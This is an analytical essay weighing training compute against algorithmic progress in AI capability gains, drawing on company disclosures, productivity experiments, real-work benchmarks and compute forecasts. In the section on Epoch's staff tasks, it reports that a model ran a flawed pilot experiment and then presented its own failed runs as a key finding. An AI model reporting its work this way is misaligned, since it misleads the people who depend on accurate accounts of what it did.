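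Even so, the disclosure limits how much of the progress can have come from larger training runs. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip can do at most about 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. If OpenAI achieved a third of that speed, the run took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. In that case, a Claude model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP used at most about five times as much compute as GPT-4.

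Five times the compute corresponds to roughly 13 points on the public ECI in the Llama 2 family and roughly 5 in Llama 3.1. A model that set a record on that index in 2026 had to beat Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154, which is 28 points above GPT-4's. If one of the Claude models trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP did so, the compute in its own training run would explain roughly a fifth to a half of its gain over GPT-4.

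That is well below the share Mertens and colleagues found at the frontier. But the newest frontier model in their sample was GPT-4.5, an exceptionally large pretraining run. If the sample had ended with one of Anthropic's more compute-efficient models, the share due to methods would probably have been larger. *My picture of the present in AI*, written from outside the companies, similarly attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress to something other than more training compute and more spending on data.

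According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability, and that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But Anthropic may be unusual. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data. Companies with weaker methods may still depend more on large runs.

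### Compute outside the final run

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

In a hypothetical example, a company runs 2,000 trials that each use 1% as much compute as its final run, which takes 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The trials together use 20 times as much compute as the final run, for a total of about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Anyone who looked only at the final run would count less than 5% of the compute behind the model. The company could double its number of trials every year and find better methods as a result, without ever training a larger model.

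Compute used to train one model can also improve another. Nesov speculates that Anthropic may have partly trained Opus 4.8 on the outputs of the larger Mythos 5 base model. Nvidia did something similar with Minitron 4B. If Anthropic did this, Opus 4.8 could stay under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP only because the company had already done a larger training run.

This research compute could support the broad claim that scaling compute produces large capability gains, but only if more of it leads to better methods. Progress may instead be limited by researchers' ideas, most of which might have worked just as well with fewer experiments. Epoch AI considers the argument that compute limits research suggestive but the evidence for it shaky.

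Anthropic has begun to publish some relevant figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. With a long record of such figures, researchers could check whether methods improve faster when research compute grows faster. Even then, they would need something like a sudden chip shortage to separate the effect of research compute from that of extra staff.

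### What the companies chose to publish

Both companies had policy arguments to support. Pachocki wanted other developers to adopt loss as a common measure, and his main example connects a low loss with spectacular results in mathematics. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that regulation of large developers should start at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>26</sup>, and its disclosure shows that the higher threshold would miss capable models. These motives don't make the numbers false, and both companies had a reason not to publish them, since Pachocki and McCandlish both say that doing so helps competitors. But an outsider can't tell which other measurements the companies left out.

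The matched cases are more reliable than most self-chosen evidence because Kaplan took the OpenAI models' losses from OpenAI's own curve. Comparisons between the companies are less reliable. On Anthropic's internal index, its unreleased November model scores 186.3 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

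A company can also change its loss without changing its product much. Kaplan's examples, reported by 机器之心, include a different learning-rate schedule at the end of pretraining and test data in an unfamiliar format. Either can make the loss look worse while leaving the model just as good after reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that developers would drift towards such choices under a binding limit, but the same choices could also cause harmless bumps in a loss curve that nobody was trying to manipulate.

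Neither company has published the compute behind each point on its curve, so the most useful figures for the returns premise are still missing. With those figures and a description of what else changed between models, researchers could estimate how much loss falls in frontier models for each tenfold increase in compute, instead of extrapolating from models thousands of times smaller. To explain gains that loss doesn't measure, they would also need to know how much compute went to reinforcement learning and research.

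Independent evaluators with access to internal data could fill some of these gaps without making the data public. METR had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Uncertainty remained even with access, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

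## Tests on real work and open research problems

A lower loss or a higher index score is useful to an employer only if the model also gets more work done. Researchers have tested whether it does by timing people who work with stronger and weaker models, and by giving models whole jobs to finish alone.

### People working with stronger and weaker models

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has twice measured how a model's training compute affects its users' output. Both papers are called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. For the first, in 2024, he had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks using one of 13 models or no AI. For each tenfold increase in training compute, the translators worked 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and they earned 16.1% more per minute. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as more skilled ones.

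The 56% figure for compute given earlier comes from Merali's 2025 experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. He recruited most of them online and screened out about 90% of applicants. Their tasks, which included evaluating vendor contracts and analysing the results of a product test, took about 26 minutes on average. Merali paid $15 for an acceptable piece of work and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it at least 5 out of 7.

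Access to any model raised people's base earnings per minute by 81%. Using a model trained with ten times the compute made much less difference, cutting the time taken by only about 6%. Given ordinary sampling error, the true effect could plausibly be anything from 16% less time to 6% more. If compute had no effect, about 31% of such experiments would still show a difference at least as large as the one observed.

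The split between compute and better methods depends on this estimate. On a logarithmic scale, progress of every kind cut the time by 8.3% a year. Training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year, which is 0.79 of a tenfold increase, so compute's contribution was

0.79 × 6.08% = 4.8% a year.

The paper attributes the remaining 3.5% to better methods. That makes compute's share of the gain 58%, though the paper gives both 56% and 58%. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the estimate is so uncertain that compute could account for anything from none of the gain to all of it. Randomly assigning people to models also can't correct for better methods used to build the models with more compute.

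Merali also had the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, and their average quality grade rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The best models scored above 6 out of 7, compared with 3.52 for people working without AI. But people working with a model averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. They improved the drafts of weak models, which would have scored 3.3 to 3.7 unedited, and made those of the strongest models worse, which would have scored 5 to 6. Many could have earned the bonus by submitting the strong model's answer unchanged, so they either didn't recognise good work or didn't trust it.

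On tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, newer models saved less time, too little to distinguish from zero. But Merali's participants had only a text chatbot with limited tools, so the result is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

A more recent pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used such agents. METR gave people eight working hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months later. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is far more than Merali's 8% a year. However, METR tested a single task that suits AI unusually well, because an agent can try a change, time the script and keep whatever works. The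 pilot also compares two whole models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of compute either.

### Work that models finish alone

Epoch AI's staff tested models on their own regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded each result against the requirements they set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each.

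Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have roughly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A careful employee would have caught some of the mistakes. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

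A model that averages 82% may still complete few tasks in full. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 82% per requirement, it would meet all 20 about 2% of the time. At 95%, that rises to 36% of the time, and at 99%, to 82%. Models could therefore improve for a long time while still needing someone to fix nearly everything, and then become good enough for many tasks within a short period.

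Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch's staff now partly automate that step of one task and have removed it from the test. This is one reason no task meets the standard yet.

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, is broader. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and graders compare a model's work with a professional's. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 had a win rate of 70.9% (Arora, *GDPVAL*, 2025). Later results are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* compares models with one another instead of with people and gives them Elo ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, while Fable 5.2 has 1,830. Opus 5.5 should therefore win about 55% of direct comparisons with Fable 5.2, but the ratings don't show how often either model would beat a professional. OpenAI also has an internal successor to GDPval with longer projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI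 Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on this test than the model it replaced, but doesn't give its overall score.

Critics of GDPval mainly complain that the instructions contain everything the model needs. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis describes a rival test of 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. In one task, the model has to find the relevant facts among about 2,000 files from a private equity deal. The best model passed 12% of the tasks in early November, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

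The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average. A project counts as a success if human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

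In October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects, or about 6 of them. Fable 5 completed 16.1% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. By 10 November, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The rate doubled about four times in just over a year. It can double only once more, to about 83%, because it can't exceed 100%.

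Better testing doesn't explain most of this rise. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* notes that the first evaluations probably understated what the models could do, but the testers had improved their methods by February 2026, when the top scores were still below 5%. More than half of the current score was gained between Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9%, and Fable 5.2. Anthropic hasn't published how much compute separates the two.

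The projects leave out conversations with clients and work that lasts for months, so the 41% figure does not apply to remote work as a whole. Models do best at audio, images, reports and organising data. They often fail when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

Which model looks better also depends on the test. Opus 5.5 ranks above Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA but completes about half as many of the freelance projects.

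*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, summarises figures OpenAI has published on its researchers' use of coding agents. The agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved.

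Naam uses figures like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's time horizons exaggerate what agents can do in practice. OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly three hours, whereas the best models had reached 12 to 16 hours on METR's tasks by the spring. Naam, like Witkin, attributes the exaggeration to the use of tasks that a computer can grade. Still, the success rate at OpenAI doubled in about seven months on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled on longer ones, so performance on real work also improved quickly.

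### Results on open problems

While these systems were failing at routine office tasks, AI solved problems that specialists had been unable to solve for decades. In early 2026, people and AI systems, separately or together, solved roughly 50 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Several of these were no harder than a challenging homework exercise. In May, an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI called this the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

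The model used known mathematical tools where nobody had successfully applied them. Mathematicians then cleaned up the proof and explored its consequences. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and others had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem in which the input is a list of conditions, each involving three of n variables. The task is to determine whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is satisfied. Trying every choice takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Under the hypothesis, cleverer methods could be faster, but their worst-case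 time would still grow at least as fast as 2<sup>cn</sup>, for some fixed c above zero.

OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example, going from 100 variables to 400 would only double it, whereas under the hypothesis it would quadruple. The algorithm isn't necessarily faster on problems of practical size, and it doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because its running time still grows faster than any polynomial. But hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems have no fast solution, and those arguments now need a different basis.

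The model found the proof on 16 October, and OpenAI verified it the next day with Lean, a program that checks every logical step, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The verified version has a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that it still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic also announced a refutation by its own AI, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. Impagliazzo was uneasy about the result and would have preferred it to come from a person who could explain the thinking behind it.

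OpenAI released two other results the same day. One is a proof of a conjecture about waves in every dimension. According to OpenAI, the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a famous geometry problem that mathematicians did not solve in three dimensions until 2025. The other result concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics.

### Why a system can do hard mathematics and fail at office work

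The model that refuted the hypothesis is internal, and nobody has published its results on freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra allows a cleaner comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 98% |
| Epoch's staff tasks, share of requirements met | 65% |
| Freelance projects at professional standard | 20.8% |

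Much of the difference comes from how easily someone can check the work. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof on each attempt, it has more than a 99% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 independent attempts. A program like Lean can discard the failures, so a researcher needs only one attempt to succeed. An assistant that gets a weekly report right 90% of the time is far more reliable per attempt, but it will produce about five bad reports a year. No program can pick those out, and an employer usually has to use whichever report arrives.

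Automatic checking also helps during training, since reinforcement learning works best where a computer can grade each attempt. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* compares this kind of training with training robots in simulation. Developers can teach a robot to walk in simulation because the floor doesn't react in complicated ways. Hammering a nail is harder to teach, because a small error in the simulated forces can lead the robot to learn a technique that fails with a real hammer. Customers and colleagues are even harder to simulate, so an AI company can't easily generate years of practice at sales or management.

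A mathematical problem also comes with a complete statement of what would solve it, but a client's request often doesn't. In one example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a large tax exemption. It didn't mention that the exemption would end around August 2027, so she could lose it if the sale fell through or dragged on. A good accountant would have told her this without being asked. Surge AI sells training data for this kind of work, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but Epoch's staff found similar ones. The blogger thezvi likewise complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

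The contrast looks sharper than it is because companies announce the problems their models solve, and outsiders don't know how many others the models attempted, whereas the averages from tests on real work include failures. OpenAI's mathematical advisory panel has recommended that companies disclose how they choose problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. With that information, researchers could calculate a success rate for open problems too.

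The mathematical results are still strong evidence of a large gain in capability. Memorisation, a common explanation for high test scores, can't explain them, because nobody had written the proofs before. The results are also relevant to the independence premise, because the same generation of models falls short of the stricter definitions of AGI. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Even by that standard, which leaves out most complete jobs, he considers Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI.

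But these results can't show how much of the gain came from compute. Pachocki noted that OpenAI's newer models had lower pretraining loss, and they probably also had better methods, more reinforcement learning and more time to think. A single discovery also has no comparison group. To isolate the effect of thinking time, OpenAI could give the same model a hundredth of the inference compute on the same problems and count how many it still solved. To study the effect of training, it could run older models with the full inference compute. Both tests would need models trained before the proofs became public.

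### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is becoming more capable but expect its effects to arrive slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they treat AI as a tool comparable to electricity or the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies, rather than as a new species that might escape human control.

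Their argument depends on distinguishing capability, reliability and adoption. A model might be able to find a dangerous clause in a contract but miss it one time in ten, so a lawyer would still have to read every contract. Even if it became reliable enough to work unchecked, a law firm would have to connect it to confidential files, decide who is liable for its mistakes, retrain staff and change how it charges clients. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says the transformation will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks of this kind. The history of electricity supports him. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings around them, which took decades.

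Merali's experiment shows one of these bottlenecks on a small scale. The models improved greatly with more compute, but the quality of people's finished work stayed the same.

Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion, objected that a change on the scale of electricity seems far from normal, even if it takes decades. Narayanan agrees about the scale, so they mostly disagree about the word "normal". A more substantial objection is that people are adopting AI unusually fast. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But that figure measures how many people use AI, so someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as a company that has reorganised its work.

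OpenAI's researchers are better evidence of fast adoption, because they have changed how they work. In October, the median researcher there used about $2,400 worth of agents' work a day at the company's public prices, 62% more than in September. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would rather give up 30% of the team's compute for three months than lose access to the best agents. But few workplaces are so well placed to adopt AI, because these researchers build the tools they use and much of their work is code that a computer can test.

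The strongest reply is that if models become reliable enough to meet the quality threshold for many tasks at about the same time, as the example with 20 requirements suggests, employers could hand over work much faster than in the past. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects shows how quickly this can happen for self-contained work. It is weaker evidence about jobs inside organisations, where someone also has to give the system access and accept responsibility for the result.

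Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that more capable models will lead to rapid economic change, but not that more compute makes models more capable or that large gains can come without AGI. Their view does not depend on progress stalling, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns that readers who moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. Their view could still undermine the growth premise indirectly. If businesses take decades to reorganise around AI, developers may earn too little in the meantime to pay for ever larger amounts of compute, as in Todd's pessimistic case.

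## Forecasts that assume compute keeps growing

The growth premise depends on whether developers can keep paying for more compute. It is easier to check than the returns premise because there is public evidence of chip sales and data centres, even though companies seldom publish what they do with the chips.

### How fast compute is growing

"Compute growth" can refer to several rates. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The chip performance that a dollar buys has risen 49% a year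 since 2023, mostly in jumps when a new generation arrived.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of around 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will eventually slow to the same rate.

The largest runs can outgrow the stock only if they last longer, use a larger share of the world's chips, or use the chips more efficiently. Epoch AI finds that the length of the largest runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year. Together with a threefold annual increase in the stock, that gives growth of 4.2 times a year. A larger share and more efficient use of the chips would have to supply the remaining factor of about 1.2. This split is rough because the figures cover different periods. All three sources of extra growth have limits,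 and without these sources the largest runs would grow only as fast as the stock, by 2.5 to 3 times a year.

### What could slow it down

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by then. Such a run would exceed GPT-4 in compute by as large a factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2.

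| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, drawn from several sites | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chip production | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Training data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Latency | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

Latency limits how fast a model can be trained, because training steps must run one after another and each takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work.

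Electricity looked like the first constraint that growing training runs would hit. Epoch AI based its estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose chips needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP takes 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and runs to last three times as long. Dividing 5,000 by 4 × 2 × 3 gives roughly 200 times the power, or about 6 gigawatts, at a time when all the data centres in the United States were using about 20 gigawatts.

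Electricity now looks like less of an obstacle. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects to have more than twice that at a single site by January 2028. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

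The length of training runs may stop growing sooner. A developer planning a very long run would do better to start later with better chips and newer methods, and would still finish earlier. Epoch AI estimates that this makes runs of more than about nine months uneconomical, and that the largest runs will reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. If developers don't compensate by adding chips faster, the fivefold growth in compute will then drop to about 3.6-fold.

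Money is the harder limit. The cost of the largest training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. This spending already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that spend the most. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry because they started with a small share. At the end of 2025, they together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the AI chips in operation. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five.

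After that, they could grow only as fast as the stock. For the stock to quadruple every year, total spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from 1% of world output, annual doubling would take spending to 8% after three years and 32% after five. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. From then on, a forecast that compute keeps growing this fast would have to assume that AI transforms the economy, which is close to assuming AGI.

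Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. This is evidence against Todd's pessimistic case, in which AI earns too little to pay for the next round of training, but it doesn't show that spending could grow another tenfold. Even if spending stopped growing, progress wouldn't stop at once, because a constant budget would keep adding chips to the stock, and each year's chips would be better than the last.

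### Turning compute into a capability forecast

A forecaster first projects effective compute, then predicts ability from it using a relationship fitted to past models. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, or log<sub>10</sub>15 = 1.18 tenfold steps. Suppose also that each tenfold step adds 12 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. That figure is only illustrative, but it gives about 14 points a year, the rate at which the best score has risen since reasoning models appeared. The last column shows how long the best score would take to rise 24 points, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

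| Compute growth | Tenfold steps a year | Points a year | Years to gain 24 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 1.18 | 14 | 1.7 |
| 2× a year | 0.78 | 9 | 2.6 |
| None | 0.48 | 6 | 4.2 |

In this example, cutting annual compute growth from fivefold to twofold slows progress by only a third, because efficiency is assumed to improve threefold a year regardless of compute. That assumption is doubtful, because finding better methods also takes compute. If efficiency growth slowed in proportion to compute growth, doubling compute every year would produce 0.51 tenfold steps a year instead of 0.78. With no growth in compute, progress would gradually stop.

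The figure of 12 points per step could also change. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year, so a forecaster in mid-2024 would have used about 5 points per step and predicted less than half of the progress that followed. Progress sped up from September 2024 because developers found new ways to use training compute, not because its growth rate more than doubled. A relationship fitted to earlier models couldn't have included those new uses.

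### Task length under a compute slowdown

The most careful forecast of a slowdown comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They model METR's time horizon as a function of effective training compute:

growth in horizon = e × (growth in training compute + growth in efficiency)

Growth rates here are logarithmic, and e measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. They then assume that efficiency depends on the compute used for experiments, and that better methods get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the long run this gives

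growth in efficiency = r × growth in experimental compute

where r is another constant. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate g, the horizon grows at the rate e(1 + r)g. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon, with no separate contribution from better methods.

To check that e is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which used essentially the same methods. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with some levelling off at the highest compute. They estimate that e is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same methods makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

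The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because models pass the easier ones before the slowdown begins. If the levelling off in the model families is real, the delays grow, and a model that completes week-long tasks half the time would arrive seven years late instead of two.

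The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that compute, not researchers' time, limits the search for better methods. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. The model leaves out AI systems that do research, which could matter much more.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI help for researchers already matters. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to a summary by Globaia. METR guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October. If the time horizon grew strictly in proportion to compute, its growth couldn't double in speed unless compute grew faster. However, the estimated speed-up falls from 2 times to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and the forecasting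 model describes long-run growth, so one company could depart from it for a year. Experimental compute may also have grown faster than training compute. If AI help continues to speed up research, a compute slowdown should delay progress less than Whitfill and colleagues predict.

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned, takes continued growth in compute as its baseline. On that path, the largest training runs reach about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2030, on chip clusters costing over $100 billion. AI companies' revenue would cover such costs if it kept growing at its recent rate. Epoch AI expected training and inference compute to grow together, rather than developers moving compute from training to inference, because a better model can do more valuable work. By extending trends in test scores, it projected that by 2030 AI would write complex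 scientific software from a description in ordinary language, help mathematicians turn sketches into formal proofs, and answer difficult questions about laboratory methods. It expected such assistants to raise productivity by 10% to 20% on the tasks they help with.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse draw a far more dramatic conclusion from similar trends. They multiply the growth in what each AI system can do by the growth in the number of systems the available chips can run, then compare the result with the growth of human research.

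| Factor | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4.5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency in pretraining | 3× |
| Improvements after pretraining | 3× |
| Efficiency of running a model of fixed ability | 10× |
| Compute available for running models | 2.5× |

The first three factors describe training. Together they have the same effect as multiplying the compute used in the largest runs by more than 30 each year. Anthropic informally estimated the threefold gain after pretraining.

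The last two factors describe inference. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, and less than three years later a better model cost $0.04. Together, cheaper inference and more chips mean that the number of copies of a model at a given level of ability can grow 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't multiply this by the training factors, because better training is one reason that models of fixed ability get cheaper. They treat 25-fold as a cautious figure for growth in "AI research effort", because developers can also use the gains to make each copy smarter.

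Newer data partly support the inference side. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times that rate. When AI research effort matches the human total, the combined effort should therefore start to grow far faster than it ever has.

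To work out what this would do to technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model with two kinds of diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. In this model, making technology advance ten times as fast first takes about 21.5 times as much research effort. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year to maintain that speed. Over a decade the total increase is

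21.5 × 1.4<sup>10</sup> ≈ 620 times.

They raise the requirement to 10,000 times, to allow for experiments and equipment that more thinking can't speed up. Their conservative scenario still easily exceeds this. In that scenario, training compute stops growing, efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, and compute for running models doubles every year. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In their model, this growth produces more than 300 years of progress at the present rate if physical bottlenecks are left out.

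Bottlenecks could still make the result less impressive than it sounds. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine. Such a decade might meet their definition without producing anything like the new drugs, aircraft and power plants of the past hundred years.

### How much slowing the argument can survive

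MacAskill and Moorhouse also claim that if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow much faster than before. Whether this is true depends on how one divides a growth rate by 100.

A hundredfold slowdown could mean that the yearly increase falls from 2,400% to 24%. AI research effort would then still grow six times as fast as human effort, and the claim would hold. But the slowdown could also mean that growth that now takes one year would take a hundred. A 25-fold increase over a century is about 3.3% a year, since 25<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 1.033. Human research effort already grows faster than that, so the claim would fail.

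Even on the favourable reading, the hundredfold slowdown rules out a century of progress in a decade. Research effort would grow by 24% a year, or 8.6-fold over ten years, while the economic model requires about 620-fold growth. If a slowdown means that everything takes longer, the trends could be about five times slower and still produce 620-fold growth, or about 3.5 times slower and still produce 10,000-fold growth. That is still a comfortable margin, and it covers growth at half the present pace, the case that Forethought, the research organisation behind the paper, uses in a shorter version of the argument.

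The shorter version also claims that current trends would have to "effectively grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual. The arithmetic roughly supports this once AI matches human researchers, because growth in AI research effort would have to slow by a factor of about 80 to fall to the 4% a year at which human research effort grows.

### Where the argument needs AGI

None of the growth factors depends on AGI. A model much less capable than a human researcher can still become cheaper to run, and companies can still buy more chips to run it.

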